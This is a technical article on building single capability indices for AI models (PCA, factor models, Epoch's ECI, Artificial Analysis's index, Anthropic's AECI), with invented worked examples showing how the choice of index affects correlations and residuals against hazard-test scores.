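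*PropensityBench* concludes that general capability is largely unrelated to this kind of safety. But with 12 models, the 95% confidence interval for the correlation of 0.10 runs from about −0.50 to 0.64, so the data are also consistent with a moderate link in either direction. A rating based on which answers people prefer is also a narrow measure of general capability.

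## Principal-component scores

Every exam has a limited range and its own quirks. Combining several exams reduces both problems, because a quirk that helps a model on one exam probably won't help it on the others. *Principal-component analysis* (PCA), a common way to combine them, finds the weighted sum of scores that spreads the models out the most.

Ruan and colleagues compared a principal-component score with single benchmarks. HellaSwag, a test of common sense, saturated quickly among large models, while weak models did no better than chance on MMLU. The principal-component score distinguished between models across about five orders of magnitude of training compute.

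### From a table of scores to one number

The procedure starts with a table with one row per model and one column per benchmark. Some cells are usually empty because nobody ran the test. The simplest remedy is to drop the incomplete rows, but this can discard a lot of data. *The Rise and Fall of G in AGI* (Krakauer, 2026) collected scores for 39 models, and only 19 had results on all five core benchmarks.

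Ruan and colleagues were missing less than 1% of their scores and filled the gaps. They put the benchmark's average in each empty cell, ran PCA, replaced the filled-in values with the first component's predictions, and repeated this until the values settled. Epoch AI filled each gap using the five models with the most similar scores. Both methods fill gaps with predictable scores, so a table with many filled-in scores makes ability look more uniform than it is.

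The table below gives invented scores, in per cent, for five models on three benchmarks, with none missing. The last two columns show the results of the calculation.

| Model | Knowledge | Maths | Coding | Component score | Average standardised score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| P | 50 | 30 | 56 | −2.41 | −1.41 |
| Q | 60 | 35 | 64 | −0.30 | 0.00 |
| R | 70 | 45 | 58 | 0.15 | 0.00 |
| S | 80 | 50 | 62 | 1.66 | 0.94 |
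| T | 90 | 40 | 60 | 0.90 | 0.47 |

The knowledge scores vary much more than the coding scores, so the next step is to standardise each benchmark by subtracting its mean and dividing by its standard deviation. The knowledge scores have a mean of 70 and a standard deviation of 14.1, so model S's score of 80 becomes (80 − 70)/14.1 = 0.71. Its maths and coding scores become 1.41 and 0.71.

The weights depend on how the benchmarks correlate. Here knowledge and maths correlate at 0.7, and coding correlates with each at 0.3. One way to find the weights is to start with a weight of 1 for every benchmark, then replace each weight with the weighted sum of that benchmark's correlations, including its correlation of 1 with itself. Knowledge and maths each get 1 + 0.7 + 0.3 = 2.0, while coding gets 1 + 0.3 + 0.3 = 1.6, or 0.8 times as much. A second round lowers coding's relative weight to 0.72, and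 after more rounds it settles at two-thirds. By convention, the squares of the weights add up to 1, which makes them 0.64 for knowledge, 0.64 for maths and 0.43 for coding.

The last step is to *project* each model onto the component, which means computing its weighted sum. For model S, this is 0.64 × 0.71 + 0.64 × 1.41 + 0.43 × 0.71 = 1.66.

The five scores on the first component have a variance of 1.9. The three standardised benchmarks each have a variance of 1, for a total of 3, so the first component captures 1.9/3, or 63%, of the variance. The second component is the weighted sum that captures the most variance while being uncorrelated with the first. Its weight on coding has the opposite sign to its weights on the other two benchmarks, and it captures another 27% of the variance. Model Q has by far the highest score on the second component.

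Q also shows the risk of filling in missing scores. If Q's coding score were missing, the procedure would estimate a below-average score from its weak knowledge and maths results, although Q has the highest coding score of the five.

Ruan and colleagues subtracted the means but did not divide by the standard deviations, because most of their benchmarks used a scale from 0 to 1. In the invented table, skipping the division would change the weights to 0.93, 0.37 and 0.06, since the knowledge scores vary the most. The first component's share of the variance would rise from 63% to 89% with no change in the models.

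### A weighted sum or a plain average

In an online discussion, a reader asked Ren and colleagues why they had used PCA for their capability index instead of averaging the benchmarks. One of the team replied that PCA is a more principled way to choose the weights, because it favours benchmarks that discriminate better between models, but suspected that a plain average would give very similar results.

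Standardising gives every benchmark the same spread, so PCA gives the most weight to the benchmarks that correlate most strongly with the others. In the invented table, coding gets a low weight because it correlates weakly with knowledge and maths, and it would get the same weight even if it were the best-designed test of the three.

The guess that plain averages would give similar results is probably right. In the invented table, equal weights capture 62% of the variance, compared with 63% for the best weights, and the two sets of scores correlate at 0.99. The rankings differ only in that Q and R tie on the average, while R is slightly ahead on the component. Krakauer's five core benchmarks have weights between 0.44 and 0.46, and equal weights would be 0.45, so that component is practically an average. When benchmarks agree this closely, choosing PCA or averaging should make little difference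 to a hazard correlation.

### One component as a yardstick, several for prediction

Ren and colleagues compared WMDP with an index that uses only the first component. They tested 26 chat models on 12 benchmarks, including MMLU, several tests of common sense, two sets of maths problems and a medical exam called MedQA. The first component captured 70.8% of the variance. In a separate test of 27 base models, which have been through pretraining but not the later training that turns a model into a chatbot, it captured 78.3%.

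The scores range from −7.56 for the smallest Qwen 1.5 chat model to 4.85 for Mixtral 8x22B Instruct. Zero is the average of the 26 models, so adding or removing a model can change every score. Post-training can also change how models rank. The chat version of Llama 3-8B scores higher than that of the much larger Qwen 1.5-72B (1.10 vs. 0.76), but the base version scores lower (0.43 vs. 2.14).

The index also represents some skills better than others. MATH, a set of competition problems, has a rank correlation of 0.84 with the component score among base models but only 0.62 among chat models. That is the lowest of the 12 benchmarks in the chat index, so the chat index is a relatively poor guide to advanced maths.

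Ruan and colleagues use several components to predict how well models will do on new tasks, a method they call *observational scaling laws*. An ordinary scaling law predicts performance from training compute, usually within one family of models. Using component scores instead lets them include many families at once, as well as closed models with no published compute figures.

Their main analysis covers 77 base models from 21 families and eight benchmarks. The first component captures nearly 80% of the variance and is a weighted average of all the benchmarks. The second emphasises maths and coding, the third mostly reflects programming, and the three together capture about 97%. The predicted score on a new task is

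score = h / (1 + e^(−P)), where P = β₁S₁ + β₂S₂ + β₃S₃ + α

S₁, S₂ and S₃ are the model's three component scores, the β values measure how much the task depends on each component, α sets the task's difficulty, and h is the highest possible score.

To test the method, Ruan and colleagues fitted it to the 47 models that had used no more compute than Llama 2-7B, then predicted the results of the 30 larger ones. The tasks included arithmetic and unscrambling words, which small models can barely do. The predictions were much more accurate than those based on compute. The team also published its formulas in May 2024, and these gave reasonable forecasts on most tasks for 20 models released over the next few months.

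The method also predicted GPT-4's results on two tests of *agents* (models that carry out a task over many steps) from the results of weaker models alone. Programming skill had a large weight in both predictions. Hacking tests like Cybench also require a model to act over many steps, so they may depend on programming in the same way. If so, two models with the same first-component score but different programming skill should get different hazard scores, and a single-index analysis would treat the difference as a residual.

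Component scores have no natural unit, so Ruan and colleagues convert them to compute. For each task, they fit a straight line, P = w log C + b, to the Llama 2 models, where C is training compute. They then run the line backwards to find how much compute a Llama 2 model would need to match any other model:

log C = (P − b) / w

Suppose the line for some task gives P = 0 for Llama 2-7B, which used 8.4 × 10²² FLOP, and P = 2 for Llama 2-70B, which used ten times as much. A model with P = 1 is halfway between them on a logarithmic scale, so its Llama 2 equivalent is 2.7 × 10²³ FLOP. If it used only 2.7 × 10²² FLOP, its recipe was ten times as efficient as Meta's for that task.

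The β values differ between tasks, so the same model can have a high Llama 2 equivalent for coding and a low one for common sense. A hazard researcher who wants one index value per model therefore can't just take the equivalent from one of these graphs. Although the equivalent is expressed in units of compute, it is a combination of benchmark scores, not an independent measure like actual training compute.

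### How much of the first component is size

Bigger models do better on nearly every benchmark, so the first component may partly measure size. Among Ren and colleagues' base models, the rank correlation between the component score and training compute is 0.965. Kearns (2025) argues in *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations* that the dominant component in such studies is a proxy for size.

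Kearns analysed 4,395 open models on 19 puzzle sets from the BIG-Bench Hard benchmark. The average rank correlation between two sets was 0.64. After Kearns subtracted the scores predicted by each model's parameter count, the average fell to 0.48. Model size therefore explains some of the agreement between the puzzle sets, but much remains.

Kearns also fitted a *factor model*, a close relative of PCA. It splits each benchmark score into a part that comes from shared abilities and a part specific to that benchmark, including measurement error. PCA has no error term, so a benchmark's quirks, such as an awkward answer format, can affect the index. In the factor model, one dominant factor accounted for 72% of the shared variance, and parameter count explained 47% of the variation in that factor.

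In Kearns's own model, parameter count influences several underlying abilities, and scores rise with those abilities along an S-shaped curve. With this model, the dominant factor disappeared, and the three largest factors accounted for 41%, 36% and 14% of the shared variance. Kearns takes this as a sign that the dominant factor was a proxy for model size. But when Kearns kept the S-shaped curve and left out parameter count, the three largest factors were almost the same, at 41%, 37% and 14%. The curve, rather than the addition of parameter count, therefore seems to have broken up the dominant factor.

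A prediction test gives better evidence. Kearns withheld one puzzle set at a time and estimated the models' abilities from the other 18. Kearns then fit the prediction on the 80% of models with the lowest scores on the withheld set and predicted the scores of the top 20%. The table shows the average squared error. The last column leaves out *temporal sequences*, a puzzle set that all three methods predicted very badly.

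| Predictor | All 19 sets | Without temporal sequences |
|---|---|---|
| Parameter count | 3.56 | 2.35 |
| Principal components | 1.47 | 0.99 |
| Size combined with underlying abilities | 1.16 | 0.89 |

Principal components beat parameter count on all 19 sets, so they contain information beyond model size. Training compute might have done better than parameter count, because it also reflects the amount of training data. Kearns's combined model had a lower error than principal components on 12 of the 19 sets, but the difference in average error is not statistically significant (p = 0.64), and most of it comes from the temporal sequences set.

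Size makes models more capable, so any good measure of ability should rise with it. But a researcher who finds that a hazard score correlates with the first component should check whether the correlation also holds among models of similar size. If it does not, parameter count might have predicted the hazard score just as well.

### Different benchmarks and different models

Near-duplicate benchmarks can change the component a lot. Suppose a researcher adds a second coding benchmark to the invented table, and every model gets the same score on it as on the first. The weight of the original coding benchmark rises from two-thirds of the weight of knowledge or maths to 1.28 times that weight, and the second coding benchmark gets the same weight. Model Q, which is weak at everything except coding, rises from fourth place to second. A plain average would also count coding twice, but PCA also increases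 the weight of benchmarks that correlate with each other. A hacking hazard score would probably correlate more strongly with the new component than with the old one.

The share of variance that the first component captures is also hard to compare between studies.

| Study | Models | Benchmarks | Standardised | First component's share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ren and colleagues, chat | 26 | 12 | yes | 70.8% |
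| Ren and colleagues, base | 27 | 12 | yes | 78.3% |
| Ruan and colleagues | 77 | 8 | no | nearly 80% |
| Krakauer | 19 | 5 | yes | 90% |

The first component's share of the variance depends on the number of benchmarks as well as on standardising. If every pair of n standardised benchmarks has the same correlation r, the share is (1 + (n − 1)r)/n. Ren and colleagues report an average correlation of 0.675 between benchmarks for the chat models. With 12 benchmarks the formula gives 70%, close to the actual figure, and with five it would give 74%. A large share therefore mostly means that the benchmarks correlate strongly, which could have many causes.

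When Epoch AI ran PCA on benchmarks created since 2023, the first component captured only about half the variance. Its largest weights are all positive and fairly similar, from 0.30 for GPQA Diamond to 0.19 for the hardest tier of FrontierMath. Epoch calls the second component "Claudiness". It has positive weights for agentic tests, such as The Agent Company (0.42) and OSWorld (0.35), and negative weights for a test of video understanding (−0.35) and the hardest tier of FrontierMath (−0.26). The five highest-scoring models on this component are all Claude models, and the five lowest-scoring are all from OpenAI.

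This second component is only borderline significant when compared with the components of randomly generated data. If it is real, Claude models would tend to have higher residuals than OpenAI models on a hazard test that involves long computer tasks.

The first component also depends on when the models came out. In Krakauer's data, release date accounts for 47% to 72% of the variation in each of the five core benchmarks. After Krakauer removed this trend, the first component's share of the variance fell from 90% to 77%, but every pair of benchmarks was still positively correlated. Models of the same age therefore differ in general ability too. The same correction would be useful for hazard scores, because two scores that both rise every year will correlate across a sample that spans several years, even if they are unrelated among models of the same age.

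Krakauer also found that the first component captured 92% of the variance among models released from March 2023 to March 2024, but 77% among those released from April to September 2024. Krakauer attributes the drop to developers beginning to specialise. That may be right, but each period has only seven models. Average scores also rose from 59% to 80%, so some benchmarks may have become too easy to separate the models, which would also weaken the correlations. Statistical tests supported a first component in both periods but did not confirm a second in either.

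Krakauer puts even more weight on a change in the component's direction, which turned by 6.4 degrees when DeepSeek V3 was added to the sample. That change is small, since the old and new weights have a cosine similarity of 0.994, where 1 means identical. In the original invented table, the component's weights are 10 degrees away from equal weights, and the two sets of scores still correlate at 0.99.

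In *AI Cartography*, Hardy, Reuel and colleagues (2026) used *confirmatory factor analysis*, in which researchers specify several possible structures in advance and test how well each one fits. They analysed answers to individual questions from six benchmarks, for more than 4,000 models on the public leaderboard that Kearns also used. Their preferred structure has a general factor that affects every answer, plus a separate factor for each benchmark. The general factor rose with parameter count at a very stable rate across the people and groups who had submitted models. Most of the benchmark-specific factors hardly rose with size. The exception was the factor for MMLU-Pro, a harder version of MMLU. This suggests that bigger models gain extra factual knowledge on top of their general ability.

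Many entries on this leaderboard are modified copies of a few base models. Ordinary PCA treats each copy as an independent model, so a popular family can strongly influence the weights. Hardy and colleagues adjusted for the shared base models.

After these adjustments, the general-factor ranking had a rank correlation of 0.86 with the leaderboard's ranking. About 90% of the models in the top tenth stayed there, but only one model in the top 1% did. Two indices can therefore correlate strongly overall and still rank different models at the top. Switching between them would hardly change a correlation across the whole sample, but it could greatly change the residuals of the leading models, which often matter most for hazard.

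### Why there is a dominant component

Epoch AI describes two possible explanations for the first component. In a "deep" world, a single underlying ability determines how well a model does at seemingly unrelated tasks, and all a developer can do is raise that ability. In a "contingent" world, models have many separate abilities, and improving each one takes separate work. Customers want models that can do everything, so developers do all of that work and the scores rise together.

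PCA can't distinguish the deep world from the contingent one. Suppose that, in the contingent world, maths and hacking are completely separate skills, and each developer spends half of its training budget on each. Developers with bigger budgets produce models that are better at both, so the two scores correlate perfectly and the first component captures all the variance. The deep world would produce the same scores. The scores would differ only if a developer stopped spending money on hacking. In the contingent world, its next model would then fall below the line relating hacking scores to maths scores.

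If the correlation between hazard and capability is deep, making a model better at research and coding also makes it better at hacking and virology, whether or not anyone wants that. Residuals would be mostly noise, and nobody could suppress a dangerous skill without making the model less capable in general. If the correlation is contingent, it reflects what developers choose to work on. They could then leave a dangerous skill undeveloped, and a correlation from past models might not hold for the next one. Leaving a skill undeveloped would be harder if it is close to a profitable one, since a developer who improves a model's coding probably also improves its hacking somewhat.

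The truth probably lies somewhere between the deep and contingent explanations. Early language models improved at many language tasks just by learning to predict text, which fits the deep explanation. Epoch sees Claudiness as slight evidence for the contingent one, because Anthropic concentrated on coding agents and its models did not become exceptional at advanced maths. It considers developers' heavy spending on specialised training data stronger evidence, though developers might buy such data even if skills transfer very well. Li and colleagues removed most of two models' WMDP knowledge with only a small drop in MMLU, which also counts against a purely deep explanation, at least for factual knowledge.

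The dispute over whether Claude Mythos Preview's hacking skill came from general or targeted training is about the same question. General training would support the deep explanation, and targeted training would support the contingent one.

Epoch suggests testing the two explanations with a benchmark of an unusual skill that developers have not trained for. A strong correlation between scores on it and the first component would favour the deep explanation. A hazard test could serve this purpose, but outsiders rarely know enough about a model's training data to tell which skills are unusual for it. Epoch also suspects that benchmarks attract more attention when the best models do badly on them, which would bias the selection of tests.

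## Aggregate indices fitted to many benchmarks

Principal-component analysis requires a full table of scores, but a table that spans several years of models is mostly empty, because testers rarely run old benchmarks on new models or very hard benchmarks on old ones. Ho and colleagues had only 1,324 of the 6,802 possible scores for their models and benchmarks, or 19%. An item response model, such as the one Epoch AI fits for the ECI, can work with an incomplete table because it estimates each AI model's ability from whichever benchmarks that model was tested on.

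### Difficulty and slope

The ECI uses the same S-shaped curve as the earlier example of the two hacking scores:

score = 1 / (1 + e^(−α(C − D)))

D is still the benchmark's difficulty, C is now the model's ECI, and α is the benchmark's slope. A model whose ECI equals D should score 50% on the benchmark.

Epoch AI's *Methodology* illustrates the slope with two benchmarks of equal difficulty (145.4). The slope is 0.08 for WeirdML, a set of unusual machine-learning tasks, and 0.21 for ARC-AGI, a set of abstract visual puzzles.

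| | WeirdML | ARC-AGI |
|---|---|---|
| Expected score at ECI 140 | 39% | 25% |
| Expected score at ECI 145 | 49% | 48% |
| Expected score at ECI 150 | 59% | 72% |
| ECI points needed to go from 20% to 80% | about 35 | about 13 |

The last row comes from solving the equation for capability, which gives C = D + log(s/(1 − s))/α, where s is the score. Going from 20% to 80% raises log(s/(1 − s)) from −1.39 to 1.39, a change of 2.77. Dividing this change by the slopes gives 2.77/0.08 ≈ 35 and 2.77/0.21 ≈ 13.

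A steep benchmark separates models of similar ability well, but only near its own difficulty. A shallow one works over a wider range but is more sensitive to noise. If a lucky run lifts a model's score from 60% to 65%, its estimated capability rises by 2.7 points if the benchmark is WeirdML, which is shallow, but by only 1.0 if it is ARC-AGI, which is steep.

### Models that share no test

Suppose model X has a score only on an old test, model Z only on a new one, and model Y on both. Each test has a slope of 0.1.

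| Model | Old test | New test |
|---|---|---|
| X | 73% | – |
| Y | 88% | 27% |
| Z | – | 50% |

By the equation, X's score of 73% on the old test means that X is 10 points above the test's difficulty, and Y's score of 88% means that Y is 20 points above it. Y is therefore 10 points more capable than X. On the new test, Y's score of 27% means that Y is 10 points below the difficulty, and Z's score of 50% means that Z is level with it, so Z is 10 points more capable than Y. Z is therefore 20 points more capable than X, although the two never took the same test.

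In practice the slopes are unknown too, and hundreds of such links disagree slightly, so fitting means finding the values that best match all the scores. The comparison depends on the links being accurate. If Y's developer had trained it on problems like those in the new test, Y might have scored 50% there. The new test would then look 10 points easier, and Z would end up only 10 points above X. The same would happen to every other model with Z's score and no results on older tests. In a hazard study, an error like this moves a whole generation of models sideways on the graph.

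Difficulty is also hard to estimate for the newest tests. Most models still do badly on them, so nearly all the scores lie on the flat lower part of the curve. Ho and colleagues think this made their fit somewhat overestimate the difficulty of the hardest benchmarks.

### The current fit

Epoch AI's *Introducing the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI)* described an index of nearly 40 benchmarks. *Included benchmarks* now lists 59, with ECI scores for 264 models. Epoch runs 13 itself, takes 32 from other organisations' leaderboards and gets 14 (including Cybench, a hazard test) from developers' reports. The total counts the old and new versions of FrontierMath separately, but the ECI uses only the new score for a model that has both.

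Before fitting, Epoch rescales the scores so that random guessing counts as zero. On a four-option exam, 25% becomes 0% and 62.5% becomes 50%. Epoch also corrects for known errors in a benchmark. The first version of FrontierMath had an error rate of 43% on its three easier tiers. If the highest achievable score was therefore 57%, a raw score of 40% would count as about 70%.

If a model has several results on one benchmark, for example with different amounts of thinking time, Epoch uses the highest. This is sensible for measuring a model's best performance, but the highest of several noisy results tends to be too high. If four settings are equally good and each result has a standard error of 3 percentage points, the highest result will be about 3 points above the true score on average. A model with only one result doesn't get this upward bias. The capability and hazard scores can also reflect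 different settings, if the hazard tester used a single setting with little thinking time.

A model needs at least four rescaled scores between 10% and 90% to get an ECI, and Epoch leaves out models from before 2023. These rules limit which models a correlation between ECI and hazard scores can include.

The current fit is *Bayesian*. It starts from a wide range of possible capabilities, difficulties and slopes, and finds how plausible each combination is, given the scores. A model's published ECI is the average of its plausible capabilities, and the 90% interval runs from the 5th to the 95th percentile. The fit doesn't use release dates or compute, so Epoch hasn't assumed that ECI scores rise with either.

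The fit also estimates how noisy each benchmark is. For an expected score μ, it assumes that actual scores have a standard deviation of

2σ√(μ(1 − μ))

where σ is the benchmark's noise level at 50%. As with a single exam, scores near the ceiling are a less precise measure of ability. *A benchmark is a sensor*, an online post that builds a simplified version of the ECI, estimates that a score of 50% on FrontierMath's hardest tier implies an ECI of 161.6 ± 0.75, while 95% implies 176 ± 4. The post assumes constant noise and warns that this works badly near the ends of the curve. With Epoch's formula, the uncertainty at 95% would be about 2.3 times as large as at 50%, or ± 1.7.

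The last step sets the units. Epoch stretches and shifts the whole scale so that Claude 3.5 Sonnet gets 130 and GPT-5 gets 150:

ECI = 130 + 20 × (C − C_Sonnet) / (C_GPT-5 − C_Sonnet)

The capabilities on the right are in the fit's original units. Suppose they are 2 for Sonnet, 4 for GPT-5 and 5 for a third model, which then has an ECI of 160. If new results raise GPT-5's capability to 4.2, GPT-5 stays at 150 and the third model falls to about 157 without being retested. Sonnet and GPT-5, the two anchors, have no error bars because their scores are fixed. Their true abilities are still uncertain, but the other models' intervals include that uncertainty.

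Published index values for the same model can change over time. *GPT-6 Astra leads on math benchmarks, but not on software engineering* (Lee) gives Claude Fable 5.1 an ECI of 164, while *The Epoch Brief* (Mantell and Stewart, 2026) gives it 166. A researcher should therefore take all index values from one download and record its date.

### How the earlier fit differed

Ho and colleagues, and Epoch in its earlier versions of the ECI, used *least squares*, which chooses the capabilities, difficulties and slopes that minimise the sum of the squared gaps between predicted and actual scores. A small penalty also pulls the estimates towards zero or, for some parameters, away from extreme values.

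Least squares gives a gap of 5 percentage points the same weight at every score, while the Bayesian fit gives it more weight near the ceiling, where the expected noise is smaller. For a given benchmark, the standard deviation at an expected score of 98% is 0.28 times its value at 50%, so a 5-point miss is 3.6 times as many standard deviations. The Bayesian fit also gives less weight to noisy benchmarks.

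The error bars are also easier to interpret than those of Ho and colleagues, who changed one model's capability until the total error rose by 5%. The resulting range shows roughly how tightly the data constrain the estimate, but the 5% threshold is a convention, and the range has no stated probability of containing the true value.

Epoch still uses least squares for its field-specific indices. According to Epoch AI's *Domain-specific ECI*, the Math ECI and the SWE ECI (for software engineering) keep each benchmark's difficulty and slope from the general fit and re-estimate each model's capability from that field's benchmarks alone. The Cyber ECI adds cybersecurity tests from outside the general index. A model with a Math ECI of 170 does as well at maths as a typical model with a general ECI of 170.

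GPT-6 Astra had an ECI of 166 in Lee's comparison, two points ahead of Claude Fable 5.1. On the SWE ECI, Astra had 164, three points behind Fable. If a hacking test depends mostly on software skill, the general ECI would predict a higher score for Astra even though Fable is more likely to do better.

### What an ECI point means

Epoch AI's *FAQ* describes the scale as linear, so in theory a rise from 100 to 110 should be as "impressive" as one from 140 to 150. The essay *General capability—and capabilities generally—have no good y-axis* disputes this because the distances between models come from an S-shaped curve that Epoch assumed. Other curves can fit benchmark scores just as well and would rank the models in much the same order, but with different gaps between them. The ECI also assumes that every benchmark's curve has the same shape apart from its difficulty and slope. The essay argues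 that without this assumption, benchmark scores would determine only the order of the models.

The criticism is right in principle, but it matters more for some statistics than others. The essay itself reports that models' ECI scores correlate at about 0.97 with their ECI ranks, so a different reasonable curve would probably change a hazard correlation only slightly across a wide sample.

Converting ECI scores to METR's time horizon stretches the scale more drastically. Epoch notes that when it launched the ECI, a gain of 5 points roughly matched a doubling of the time horizon, so 10 points would match roughly a fourfold increase. The table applies this conversion to the five invented models from the start, assuming a time horizon of one minute for model A.

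| Model | Index | Time horizon (minutes) | Hazard score | Residual on the index | Residual on the time horizon |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 110 | 1 | 32 | +2 | −8 |
| B | 120 | 4 | 38 | −2 | −2 |
| C | 130 | 16 | 56 | +6 | +14 |
| D | 140 | 64 | 46 | −14 | −3 |
| E | 150 | 256 | 78 | +8 | 0 |

The rank correlation is 0.90 on both scales, since stretching the scale doesn't change the order. The slope changes from 1 hazard point per index point to 0.15 hazard points per minute. The Pearson correlation barely changes, from 0.88 to 0.89, but only because of these particular hazard scores. If the scores had been 30, 40, 50, 60 and 70, exactly on a line when plotted against the index, it would have fallen from 1.00 to 0.83.

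The residuals change the most. On the index, model D's hazard score is low enough to suggest that its dangerous skill was suppressed. On the time horizon, D is close to the line and C looks unusually hazardous. Neither scale is the correct one, so a claim that a model is less hazardous than its capability predicts is more convincing if it holds on both. It is also more convincing if less capable models score higher on the hazard test, because stretching a capability scale does not change the order of the models.

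The same gain in ECI also has different effects on different benchmarks. Five extra points multiply a model's odds of success by about 1.5 on WeirdML and 2.9 on ARC-AGI. In the *Rasch model*, a simpler item response model in which every benchmark has the same slope, the factor would be the same on every benchmark. Stanford AIMS Lab's *Conclusion*, a textbook chapter, describes models with varying slopes as giving up this kind of property to fit the data more flexibly. Since real benchmarks' slopes vary a lot, Epoch's choice to let them vary in the model seems reasonable, but it makes ECI points harder to interpret.

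The mix of benchmarks can also distort the scale. ECI scores began to rise faster in 2024, around when reasoning models appeared. The y-axis essay points out that many new maths, coding and reasoning benchmarks appeared around the same time, with slopes about 1.5 times as steep as those of older benchmarks. Tests that suit the new models could make their progress look faster than it was. Epoch found the same acceleration in a set of maths benchmarks and in time horizons, which counts against this explanation. The essay argues that both could share the distortion, but calls its own case far from conclusive. If the essay is right, recent models' ECI scores are too high relative to older models' scores, and their hazard residuals are too low.

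Benchmark training would have a similar effect on the results for particular developers. Epoch AI sees some evidence that developers of open-weight models (those that anyone can download) optimise for benchmarks more aggressively. An inflated ECI makes the predicted hazard score too high, so these models could look safer than they are.

### How uncertainty flattens the line

Random error in the index weakens a correlation by the square root of the index's reliability, as with noisy compute estimates. Its effect on the regression slope is larger. The slope is the covariance of index and hazard divided by the variance of the index. Independent error leaves the covariance unchanged on average but adds to the variance, so

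observed slope = true slope × reliability

Suppose the true slope is 1. Each ECI has a 90% interval of ± 3.3 points, which is a standard deviation of 3.3/1.645, or about 2. The effect then depends on how widely the models' true abilities vary:

- With a standard deviation of 15, the reliability is 225/(225 + 4) = 0.98, and the observed slope is 0.98.
- With a standard deviation of 3, as in a group of leading models, the reliability is 9/(9 + 4) = 0.69, and the observed slope is 0.69.

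In the second group, a model whose true ability is 6 points above average should have a hazard score 6 points above average. The flattened line predicts only about 4, so the model's residual is about +2 even though its hazard score is exactly what its ability implies. The weakest models in the group get negative residuals for the same reason. Random error in the hazard score scatters the points and weakens the correlation, but on average it does not flatten the line.

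This calculation overstates the effect of measurement error if it treats the whole of Epoch's interval as independent error. Part of the uncertainty comes from the two anchors, and it stretches or shifts all the other models' scores together. That changes the slope's units but has little effect on the correlation. A better method is to repeat the regression on many complete sets of plausible scores from the Bayesian fit, which keeps the models' errors linked.

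Stretching an index's scale doesn't change the models' ranks, but random error can. In October 2026, Mantell and Stewart put GPT-6 Astra and Claude Opus 5.5 in joint first place, with Gemini 4 Argon and Claude Fable 5.1 tied just behind them. A rank correlation among these four would depend mostly on noise.

### A weighted average

Artificial Analysis, a company that tests AI models, uses a simpler index. According to its *Intelligence Benchmarking Methodology*, version 5.0.1 of the index combines nine tests in four categories (knowledge work, coding, science and general), and each category counts for 25% of the total. Raschka, in *AA Intelligence Index*, gives the category scores for Mistral Large 4 as 40.6, 18.9, 13.0 and 31.7. They average 26.05, and the official total is 26.0.

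Every model takes the same tests, so the index needs no estimates of difficulty, and a new model doesn't change the scores of the others. Although the categories have equal weights, those in which models differ most have the most influence on the index, as in a principal-component analysis of unstandardised scores.

The tests also need replacing as models improve, and averaging doesn't put scores from the old and new tests on a common scale. In June 2026, Claude Fable 5 ranked first on version 4.1 of Artificial Analysis' Intelligence Index with a score of 60. Artificial Analysis' *OpenAI has the #2 model in the Intelligence Index* (2026) reports that by November, Gemini 4 Carbon also had a score of 60 but ranked behind GPT-6.2 Astra and Claude Fable 5.2. The two 60s come from different sets of tests and don't imply equal ability. A hazard study that covers several years needs a fitted index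 like the ECI, or new runs of the same tests on the old models.

The two indices can rank the same pair of recent models differently. GPT-6 Astra and Claude Opus 5.5 shared first place on the ECI in October, while Opus 5.5 led by about two points in the November scores from Artificial Analysis.

### Anthropic's internal version

Anthropic introduced its own version of the ECI, the AECI, in the system card for Claude Mythos Preview. (A *system card* is a developer's report on a model's abilities and risks.) The AECI uses Epoch's equation with about 300 models, mostly from Epoch's public data, and hundreds of benchmarks, mostly internal. Few models have results on both internal and public benchmarks, so the two sets of results are only loosely connected. Anthropic therefore warns against comparing AECI scores with public ECI scores.

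The AECI uses many benchmarks, but most were too easy for Mythos Preview, so that model's score is very uncertain. To get error bars, Anthropic refitted the index 100 times, each time with a random 80% of the benchmarks. The error bars show how much the score depends on which of Anthropic's benchmarks are included, but not how it would change with benchmarks that Anthropic doesn't use. Anthropic calls benchmark selection its greatest uncertainty and says that a different reasonable selection could emphasise or de-emphasise the model's strengths.

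Anthropic wanted to know whether its progress was speeding up, so it fitted one line to the models before a chosen break and another to those after it. The notes in *Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI)* list the slopes from the system card's graph, in AECI points per year:

| Break at | Before | After | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 14.8 | 29.6 | 2.00 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 15.5 | 28.8 | 1.86 |
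| Claude Opus 4.6 | 15.7 | 67.4 | 4.28 |

The last ratio is so high because Mythos Preview is the only model after the break. All three suggest that progress sped up, but the size of the speedup depends heavily on a choice that the data don't determine.

The system card for the next model, Claude Opus 4.7, puts the earlier trend at 13.6 points a year. It places Opus 4.7 about 1.0 point above that trend and Mythos Preview about 5.8 points above, as quoted in *Over eight months of progress in two*. Part of the change in the trend probably comes from a corrected mistake. *Predicting Time Horizon from Anthropic's Internal ECI* reports that Anthropic first assigned the score of 130 to the October 2024 version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet, while Epoch assigns it to the original June version.

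Ho and colleagues' scores show roughly how much this matters. They put the June version at 1.81, the October version at 1.97 and GPT-5 at 2.65. With GPT-5 at 150, one of their units would be worth 20/(2.65 − 1.81) ≈ 24 points with the June version as the other anchor, which is correct, and 20/(2.65 − 1.97) ≈ 29 points with the October version. The mistake would therefore increase every distance between scores by nearly a quarter. It would not affect a correlation within one system card, but combining scores from both cards would give misleading results.

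The AECI can also understate a specialised improvement. Zvi (2026), in *Anthropic Risk Report*, describes an internal Anthropic model that was only 1.5 AECI points ahead, about a month of progress, although it did far better on a test of whether models could replace Anthropic's researchers. Zvi guesses that the AECI understates this model because Anthropic did not give it a full range of general skills. Epoch likewise warns that highly specialised models may get low ECI scores. A specialised coding model could therefore be far above the line on a hacking test simply because its index score is low.

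For outsiders, the main drawback is that they cannot recalculate the AECI or check which tests it contains, including whether any are hazard tests.

### More than one ability

A single number predicts many benchmark scores well. In Ho and colleagues' fit, the average R-squared was 0.71 for benchmarks with more than 25 scores and 0.81 for those with more than 40. On GeoBench, a test that involves images, Gemini models did better than predicted and several Claude models did worse, which is the reverse of the pattern on SWE-bench Verified.

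A *multidimensional item response model* gives each AI model several abilities. Each test has a weight for every ability, and the weighted sum takes the place of αC in the ECI's equation. With two abilities,

score = 1 / (1 + e^(−(w₁A₁ + w₂A₂ − d)))

where A₁ and A₂ are the model's abilities, w₁ and w₂ are the test's weights, and d sets its difficulty. Suppose one model has a science ability of 2 and a coding ability of 0, and another has the reverse. An index that averages the two abilities gives both models a 1. On a virology exam with weights of 0.9 for science and 0.1 for coding, and d = 1, the first model scores 69% and the second 31%. A single index would turn this difference in scientific skill into two large residuals.

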